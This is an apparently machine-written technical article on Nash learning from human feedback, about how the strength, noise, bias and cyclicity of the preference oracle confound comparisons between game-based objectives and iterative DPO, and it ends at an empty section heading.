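# Preference oracle strength as a confound in Nash learning from human feedback

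## The preference game, the oracle and the problem of telling their effects apart

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses, which it treats as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose response wins the comparison receives the payoff. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as an alternative to the usual approach of training a language model to maximize a numerical score.

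A preference oracle is whatever judges each comparison. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term for both human labelers and scoring models. Researchers usually use a model instead of people, because a single training run needs hundreds of thousands of judgements. The word "oracle" does not imply that the judgements are correct. Oracle strength here means how well the oracle's judgements match those of the people it stands in for, on the responses that the trained model produces.

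A model trained with a game may outperform another because of the game, or because its oracle was better than the one used to train the other model. Many of the experiments changed the game and the oracle together. Most trained models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters between 2023 and 2025.

### Reward models, the Bradley-Terry formula and DPO

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and use those preferences to fit a reward model, which scores each response with a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

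The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Since the rewards lie on a line, the formula rules out cycles: if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A is likely to beat C.

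The last phase maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the practical grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on.

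Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$:

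$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} \right).$$

Ordinary gradient descent on this loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers.

The original, offline form of DPO learns from a fixed collection of response pairs, and the policy's responses drift away from those in the collection as training goes on. Iterative DPO addresses this by sampling new responses from the current policy in every round and having the oracle label them. *OPTune* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the policy generates two responses per prompt and a reward model picks the better one. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from an 8-billion-parameter model that won 10.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. Offline DPO brought it to 22.5% and iterative DPO to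 31.3%. Game methods for language models also sample new responses, so iterative DPO is the fair baseline for them. A comparison with offline DPO would also credit the game method with the gains from new data.

### The two-player game

Munos and colleagues drop the assumption that every response has a score. They begin with the preference probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ itself and require only that the two directions add up to one. Averaging over prompts and over the responses of two policies gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the rate at which $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$. The first player's payoff is this rate and the second player's is one minus it. The policy they look for is

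$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy with the best result against its worst opponent. When both players use it they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching alone.

This Nash policy, $\pi^*$, wins at least half the time against every other policy. The older literature on learning from comparisons calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. Against a copy of itself, $\pi^*$ wins exactly half the time, and because that pair is an equilibrium, no other policy can do better against $\pi^*$ than the copy does.

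Munos and colleagues use an example with three responses and three equally common kinds of people to show how the Nash policy differs from a reward-maximizing one. Across the whole population, response 2 beats response 1, response 1 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 2, each two times in three. Any policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to another policy. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time and scores one half against every policy. If one of the three groups becomes slightly rarer, a reward model scores one response a little higher than the others, and the reward-maximizing policy gives only that response.

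In practice the game has a KL penalty too. With $\mu$ for the starting model and $\tau$ for the price of moving away from it, the payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu).$$

A player's payoff falls as it moves away from the starting model and rises as its opponent does. Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but the guarantee of winning at least half the time is weaker. Rearranging the payoff shows that a rival further from the starting model than $\pi^*$ may beat it, with a win rate above one half by at most $\tau$ times the extra distance. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore state the guarantee only for when the KL terms are negligible.

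The $P$ in these formulas comes from the oracle, so a policy can be unbeatable according to the oracle and still lose when people judge. Noise, bias and cycles in the oracle's preferences all affect where the equilibrium lies. If the oracle is a scalar reward model, the response with the highest score has at least an even chance of beating any other response. Without the KL penalty, always giving that response both solves the game and maximizes the reward. The two objectives differ in principle only when the oracle can represent preferences that a single score cannot, or when the penalty and the loss function treat the same preferences differently.

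### One round of training

The first NLHF experiments used reinforcement learning with the oracle's preference as the reward. Nearly all the later ones share a simpler loop, which also serves for iterative DPO:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current policy.
2. Query the oracle about those responses.
3. Choose a winner and a loser for each prompt.
4. Update the policy on the chosen pairs.
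5. Repeat with new prompts and the updated policy.

Three rounds of about 20,000 prompts are typical. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, set $K$ to 5, compare every response with every other, and keep the ones with the highest and lowest average scores. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 8 and, with a pairwise oracle, run a knockout tournament. Four first-round matches split the responses into winners and losers, three more find the best of the winners, three find the worst of the losers, and a final match checks that the best beats the worst. This takes 11 queries per prompt, or about 220,000 per round, whereas comparing all eight responses with each other would take 28 per prompt.

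In this loop, the oracle always determines which responses become the training pair, and in some methods it also supplies the training target. DPO and the loss of Zhang and colleagues use only which response won. The method of Wu and colleagues uses the oracle's estimated win rate itself, and raises a response's probability more the further its win rate lies above one half. Once the pairs are fixed, an oracle that orders responses correctly but is badly overconfident would do little harm to the first two methods, but could do more to the third.

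Finally, the oracle can affect which model is selected from the many that training produces with different settings and at different points in the run. Wu and colleagues chose their hyperparameters (learning rate and similar settings) by the win rate that their training oracle gave on held-out prompts. They took the model after the first epoch of each round rather than using the oracle to choose a checkpoint. When the oracle is used for tuning, replacing it can change the settings of the run as well as the labels.

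### Four kinds of oracle

The smallest oracle in these experiments is PairRM, a pairwise ranker with 0.4 billion parameters. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced it to pick the best of several chat models' answers to the same question. PairRM takes the prompt and both candidates as input together, because the differences between good answers are often too subtle to detect by scoring each answer alone. Its output can depend on which candidate comes first, so Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order during training.

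A scalar reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number. Ranking $K$ responses with it takes only $K$ evaluations, which is one reason Dong and colleagues preferred it for their own training runs. Another is that they could easily subtract a length penalty from its output.

A larger pairwise preference model compares two responses, as PairRM does, but is built on a full-sized language model. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer "A" or "B" after reading two responses, and took the relative probability of the two letters as the preference. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, without such fine-tuning. Direct Nash Optimization, another game-based method from 2024, used GPT-4 as its judge.

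These are types of oracle, and an oracle's type is distinct from its strength. Dong and colleagues built three of the four on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which uses fixed pairs of responses and measures the percentage in which the oracle picks the known better response.

| Oracle on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
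| LLM judge (prompt only) | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The judge is the weakest of the three here because it runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, so this result may not apply to a judge that runs on GPT-4. The two trained oracles differ by 8.3 points on reasoning and by at most 2 points elsewhere. Replacing this scalar model with this pairwise model therefore gives an oracle that can express cycles and is also better at judging code and mathematics. A gain from the swap could come from either difference.

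RewardBench is a limited measure of oracle strength. Its pairs are fixed, whereas an oracle in training judges whatever the current policy writes, and a higher score on the benchmark does not necessarily lead to a better trained model. Accuracy also hides systematic biases. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between reward and response length of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model, and 0.06 for their own. An oracle that favours length keeps pushing the policy towards longer answers each round.

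### How the experiments score the finished models

The evaluator that scores the finished policy is in principle separate from the oracle used to train it. Three chat benchmarks are common in this literature, and all use a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with one of its own, and the raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long responses, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for length. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues give a raw win rate of 30.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained by iterative DPO with PairRM, and 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. With length control, the Mistral model falls to 26.4% and GPT-4 rises to 30.2%.

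Arena-Hard consists of 500 harder questions, mostly technical, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Trained models' MT-Bench scores often differ by a few tenths of a point or less.

None of these scores is very stable across papers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model, has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in the tables of Dong and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, but 24.8% in that of Zhang and colleagues. The judge's configuration matters more. Dong and colleagues report 31.3% for their final model, and 37.2% for the same model under another AlpacaEval configuration. They also mention that they could reach 44.8% with a model that did much worse on academic tests, which they chose not to present. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence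 of anything, even if both used the same oracle.

Best-of-$n$ reranking shows what an oracle contributes without any training. The model writes $n$ responses to each prompt, and the oracle picks one to send to the evaluator. With PairRM choosing among 16 responses, Wu and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate of an unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 22.5%. The experiment used neither a game objective nor DPO, so the whole gain came from PairRM's choices.

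### Separating the objective from the oracle

A confound is a second difference between two groups that could by itself explain the gap in their results. Munos and colleagues pointed to one in their own experiments, where the Nash policies learned from a pairwise preference model and the RLHF baseline learned from a reward model. They wrote that a full comparison would have to account for the quality of the two learned models, so they did not claim that either method was superior.

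The remedy is to train every combination. The numbers in this table are invented, and stand for win rates in percent:

| | Weak oracle | Strong oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 20 | 28 |
| Game objective | 23 | 35 |

Suppose a paper trains only two of these models, iterative DPO with the weak oracle and the game objective with the strong one, and reports an improvement from 20 to 35. The 15-point gain is real, but the two scores don't show how much of it came from the oracle and how much from the objective. If iterative DPO with the strong oracle had also scored 35, and the game objective with the weak oracle had scored 20, the whole gain would be due to the oracle. If those two scores had been swapped, the whole gain would be due to the objective. Comparing the other two models can even suggest that iterative DPO is the better method, since it scores 28 with the strong oracle while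 the game objective scores 23 with the weak one.

With all four scores, we can calculate each main effect separately. The objective's main effect is its average gain across the two oracles. It adds 3 points with the weak oracle and 7 with the strong one, so its main effect is 5. Switching to the strong oracle adds 8 points with one objective and 12 with the other, so the oracle's main effect is 10. In any table of this shape, the two main effects add up to the difference between the opposite corners, here 15, so those two scores alone give the sum of the effects but not the size of each.

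The interaction is how much the gain from one factor changes with the other factor. Here it is 7 minus 3, or 4 points, so the game objective adds 4 points more when the oracle is strong. When the interaction is large, a gain from the game objective measured with one oracle may not hold with another. There is some theoretical reason to expect an interaction, because the game and reward maximization can have the same solution when the oracle is a scalar reward model. The interaction could also be negative, if a better oracle made the choice of objective matter less.

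The table isolates the two factors only if all four cells use the same starting model, prompts, number of responses and evaluator, and are tuned equally carefully. The scores must also be fairly precise. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 questions is counted as an independent win or loss, a raw win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The standard error is about 2.3 points for the difference between two models and about 3.2 for an interaction, which combines four scores. The last two figures should be somewhat lower because all the models answer the same questions, but chance differences between training runs push them up. Zhang and colleagues trained both iterative DPO and their game objective with a scalar and a pairwise oracle, and their table has one score per benchmark for each of the four combinations.

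## How noise, bias and cycles in the preference signal change the equilibrium

An oracle can be weak in several ways, each with a different effect on the game, but the table of four models treats oracle strength as a single factor with two levels. Random errors shrink every preference towards 50% but do not change the unbeatable policy. A consistent bias towards an irrelevant feature, such as length, changes that policy. Cycles determine whether the game can offer anything that a reward cannot. The formula for the equilibrium with a KL penalty makes all three effects easy to calculate.

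### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

Suppose the opponent already plays the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$. The opponent's own KL term is then a constant, and for a given prompt the player maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[P(y \succ \pi^*)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the rate at which response $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi^*$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. This is the RLHF objective with a win rate in place of the reward, so its solution has the same exponential form. In equilibrium, the best reply to $\pi^*$ is $\pi^*$ itself, which gives

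$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

for reward maximization. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in logarithms and describe it as the fixed point that every NLHF algorithm is after. Because $\pi^*$ stands on both sides, an algorithm generally has to approach it step by step.

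With only two responses the circularity disappears. If the oracle prefers A to B with probability $p$, then A's win rate against any mixture of the two is higher than B's by exactly $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, and

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\, e^{(p - 1/2)/\tau}.$$

For example, suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, with $p = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The exponent is 2, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the trained policy gives A 88% of the time.

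### Random noise

Suppose that each label comes out reversed with probability $e$, whatever the responses are. The oracle then reports A as the winner either when A won and the label was right, or when B won and the label was wrong:

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Randomly flipping 25% of comparisons reduces a preference of 0.90 to 0.70 and one of 0.70 to 0.60. A judge that tosses a coin for half of its comparisons has the same effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for language models that sometimes choose at random.

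As long as $e$ is below one half, noise shrinks every margin by the same factor and reverses none. Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change its equilibria, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy stays the same.

With the penalty, the noise shrinks the preference term but leaves the KL terms at full size. Dividing the whole payoff by $1-2e$ shows that the noisy game has the same equilibrium as a clean game with the coefficient

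$$\tau' = \frac{\tau}{1-2e}.$$

Flipping 10% of labels raises the effective $\tau$ by a quarter, flipping 25% doubles it, and flipping 40% multiplies it by five. In the two-response example, flipping 25% of labels reduces the share of A from 88% to 73%, and halving $\tau$ restores it. An experiment that trains with a clean and a noisy oracle at the same $\tau$ will therefore show an oracle effect that retuning $\tau$ could remove.

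That result assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, noise does more harm because the smaller margins are harder to detect. It takes about 100 comparisons to distinguish a preference of 0.60 from 0.50 by two standard errors. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the preference falls to 0.55 and it takes about 400. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$. In the knockout tournament of Zhang and colleagues, the best of eight responses has to win three matches in a row. If each result were wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the best response would win the tournament only 42% of the time.

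Theoretical bounds support the same conclusion. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) study a cautious algorithm that learns the game from a fixed dataset of $n$ labelled pairs. They prove that its guaranteed payoff falls short of the equilibrium's by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how poorly the dataset covers comparisons between the equilibrium policy and its rivals. They expect $C$ to be enormous in practice, since even two sizes of Google's Gemma model had a KL divergence of 456 on their prompts. They therefore argue for querying the oracle during training.

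Lowering the KL coefficient to compensate for noise can also increase the error from limited data. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the error of iterative DPO under the Bradley-Terry model by a sum of two terms. The first comes from stopping after a limited number of rounds and is proportional to the coefficient. The second comes from limited data and is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so halving the coefficient doubles it. The sum is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

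### Systematic bias

Suppose that people prefer a short answer to a long one with probability 0.60, and that the oracle adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. The log-odds of the short answer are $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Subtracting 0.8 leaves $-0.39$, so the oracle prefers the short answer with probability of about 0.40.

The oracle's preference for the short answer is now below one half. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy therefore switches from always giving the short answer to always giving the long one, even though people would choose the short one 60% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the short answer's share falls from 73% to 27%. Collecting more labels from the same oracle would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong value, 0.40, more precise.

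Reducing $\tau$ makes the outcome worse here. At $\tau = 0.05$ the short answer's share is 12%, whereas an unbiased oracle would have brought it to 88%. So noise is a reason to lower $\tau$, while bias is a reason to raise it. Ye and colleagues say the penalty's strength reflects how much developers trust the oracle, which fits bias better than pure noise.

Benchmark accuracy can rank such oracles in the wrong order. The length bias in this example reverses a judgement only when a majority of less than 69% prefers the shorter answer. On a benchmark of clear-cut pairs, the biased oracle could therefore score 100%, while an unbiased one that flips 25% of its judgements at random would score about 75%. Yet only the noisy oracle has the correct Nash policy. PairRM appears to favour long answers, so it may have a similar problem that its accuracy doesn't reveal.

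The distinction between noise and bias is also less clear for trained models than for people. A neural network that misjudges a pair will usually misjudge it again when shown the same pair in the same order. Errors that may look random across many pairs therefore act as a bias on any one pair. The policy then moves towards the responses the oracle overrates. Ye and colleagues call this over-optimization and expect it whenever developers train a preference model on limited data and optimize hard against it.

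*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly even preferences, where an apparent advantage may be statistically indistinguishable from noise. If an estimate falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the unregularized policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B. With $\tau = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the regularized policy's share of A falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. The paper's method lets the opponent also choose the preference probabilities, within a set distance of the oracle's estimates. The resulting policy has the best guaranteed win rate over all the probabilities in that range. In summarization experiments, separate LLM judges preferred this policy to one trained with Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, in five of six configurations.

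The guarantee holds only if people's real preferences lie within the set. In the distance that Ahmed and colleagues use, moving a single pair from 0.40 back to 0.60 takes up 0.08 of the allowance, which covers the sum over all pairs. A length bias affects many pairs at once, so the set may have to be very wide to include those preferences, and a policy that must do well across such a set has to be conservative in all its responses.

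### What is left of the game with a scalar oracle

A scalar oracle rules out cycles, so without a KL penalty the game and reward maximization have the same solution. For example, if three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the other two, and the optimal policy under either objective always chooses it.

With a penalty, the two objectives still differ because the exponent contains a reward in one and a win rate in the other. When two responses are nearly evenly matched, a reward gap of $d$ changes the preference probability by about $d/4$, so the game with coefficient $\tau$ behaves roughly like reward maximization with coefficient $4\tau$. For larger gaps, the win rate levels off while the reward keeps growing. The next table compares the two objectives for a pair of responses that the starting model gives equally often. The coefficient is 1 for reward maximization and 1/4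 for the game, so that the two agree when the responses are closely matched.

| Oracle's preference for the better response | Reward gap | Its share after reward maximization | Its share after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 88% |

For the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the same coefficients give shares of 67%, 24% and 9% under reward maximization and 62%, 26% and 12% in the game.

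The levelling-off can help when the oracle makes extreme mistakes. If a reward model wrongly gives one of two equally good responses 10 extra points, reward maximization with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies that response's odds by about 22,000, while the game with a coefficient of 1/4 multiplies them by at most 7.4. A game objective could therefore outperform reward maximization when the scalar oracle is flawed, but developers might get much of the same benefit by clipping the rewards or raising the KL coefficient.

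Munos and colleagues give an example in which maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate lead to different policies, even though the Bradley-Terry formula describes the preferences perfectly. The three responses have rewards 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and a constraint requires any policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third response averages only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. The second response's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot, but a response can count for at most one win per comparison, however high its reward.

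These differences come from using the win probability as the payoff. Ye and colleagues point out that the log-odds, $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, would serve as well, and that they use the probability mostly for historical reasons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the log-odds are simply $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, so the payoff becomes

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

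Neither player's choice affects what the other should do. Each solves the ordinary RLHF problem alone, and the game has collapsed completely.

In experiments with a scalar oracle, a game method may outperform iterative DPO, but the gain cannot come from handling cycles. It has to come from the scale of the payoff, the way it levels off, the loss function or the tuning. Using the same KL coefficient for both methods also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the same number can produce a different amount of regularization in each.

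### Cycles

Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. As in the earlier example with three kinds of people, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Each response then beats the Nash policy with probability $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$.

Random flips shrink all three margins in proportion, so they don't change the mixture, but an error in one pair does. For example, if the oracle puts A's chance of beating B at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the Nash policy chooses A and B 40% of the time each and C 20%.

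A scalar reward model can't represent the ring, and the scores it learns depend on which policy produced its training pairs. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy. If the policy gave all three responses equally often, they all get the same score. If it gave B half the time and the others a quarter each, the win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. A policy that maximizes this reward always gives A, even though C beats A 70% of the time. Refitting the reward model on data that consists mostly of A would then give C the highest score.

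Many cycles don't affect the Nash policy, however. If a fourth response, D, beats each response in the cycle 60% of the time, the policy always gives D. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that the unregularized Nash policy mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. A reward model therefore can't represent a cycle among mediocre answers, but it still leads to the right policy if it ranks D first.

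In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build an oracle around this distinction. They split the log-odds of each preference into a difference of scores and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero, and they test the model partly on artificial cycles. The ring at 0.7 has only the cyclic part, and the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0 has only the scores. Real preferences could contain any mix of the two.

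### How often preferences are cyclic

Liu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that cycles are common. They assume that at least three labellers each rank $n$ responses by repeated random draws, in which better responses are more likely to come up early. As $n$ grows, the probability that the majority's preferences contain at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The probability that some response beats all the others goes to zero much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers.

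These results are about large numbers of responses, none of which is overwhelmingly better than the rest, but a typical experiment compares five or eight. When three labellers rank three responses at random, the majority preference is cyclic in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. So a large set of responses can be almost certain to contain a cycle even though most groups of three have none.

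*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) measured how often LLM judges have cyclic preferences. Two judges compared three chat models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, and the test was repeated for four different trios of chat models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo for 20.9% to 22.9%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three chat models were about equally good, which is the closest case to preference training, where all the responses usually come from the same policy.

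Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles are probably errors. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios, only slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as favouring the answer in a particular position. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions and presented each pair in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 chat models. Both judges date from 2023, so current ones may produce fewer cycles.

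Chawla and colleagues tested seven newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model repeatedly compared pairs from sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations or radioactive half-lives. In nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the choices, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the prompt fixed. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

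The test requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. Preferences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 fail it without forming a cycle, so the result doesn't mean that nearly all the models' preferences were cyclic. Chawla and colleagues explain the failures as a mixture of several consistent rankings within one model, and for city populations they estimated that OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of almost five. These rankings don't necessarily reflect a diversity of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, so at least in that task the extra rankings are mistakes, and a game objective that reproduced them would be fitting the oracle's errors.

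There is less evidence about people, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate of cycles for human judgements of language-model responses. Ye and colleagues cite psychological research on inconsistent choices. They also mention that Bradley-Terry reward models typically agree with about 70% of human labels, and take this as a hint that the formula is too simple. Noise could explain that figure equally well. If a quarter of labels were flipped at random, even a perfect model of people's real preferences would agree with only 75% of them.

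Noise can also make a pairwise model fit better than a scalar one when the underlying preferences contain no cycles. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and 25% of preference labels are flipped. The recorded preferences are then 62% for the better response in each neighbouring pair and 69% for the top response over the bottom one. A scalar model that matches the two 62% figures must predict 72% for the third pair, while a pairwise model can match all three. Higher accuracy from a pairwise oracle is therefore not evidence that people's preferences contain cycles, or that satisfying them requires a game objective.

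## Nash-MD: the first experiments and their two preference models

In 2023, Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on one task, summarization, with their Nash-MD algorithm. They used a preference model with 3 billion parameters to compute the payoffs during training, and PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google language model, to judge the finished policies. They also published win rates under the training preference model, so we can compare the two judges on the same policies. The order of the game-trained policies hardly changes between judges, but most of their lead over the RLHF baseline disappears under PaLM 2 Large.

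### How Nash-MD works

Each update has two steps. The first mixes the current policy $\pi_t$ with the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tau$ the KL coefficient. This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities. If the current policy prefers A to B at odds of 9 to 1 and the starting model gives them equally often, a weight of 0.125 on the starting model produces odds of 6.8 to 1.

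The second step raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})}.$$

This is a mirror-descent update (the "MD" in the name). $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that maximizes $\eta$ times the win rate against the mixture, minus the KL divergence from the mixture.

Ordinary online mirror descent uses the current policy as the opponent. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can circle around the equilibrium, and often only the average of all past policies converges. Storing and sampling from many past language models takes a lot of memory and compute. Munos and colleagues prove that with Nash-MD the latest policy converges without averaging, and that after $T$ exact updates its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With the experiments' $\tau$ of 0.008 and 10,000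 updates, this bound is 12.5, which is too loose to show that the trained policies were near the equilibrium.

Later work has weakened the case for the mixture. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the latest policy also converges under a simple form of self-play, though the analysis suggests a possible stability problem. Zhang and colleagues sample from the current policy alone because doing so is easier to implement.

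The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, replaces the exact update with a policy gradient. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response $y$ and the mixture writes an opposing response $y'$. The algorithm then changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Sampling whole responses from a geometric mixture is impractical, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution. They also control the starting model's weight in the mixture with a separate parameter, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the policy plays against itself, and at $\beta = 1$ it learns a best response to the fixed starting model.

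$\beta$ also affects the policy that training would converge to. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the mixture at the end of training is the Nash policy with a coefficient of $\tau/(1-\beta)$. The policy that developers would keep is a best response to that mixture and lies further from the starting model.

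### The summarization experiment

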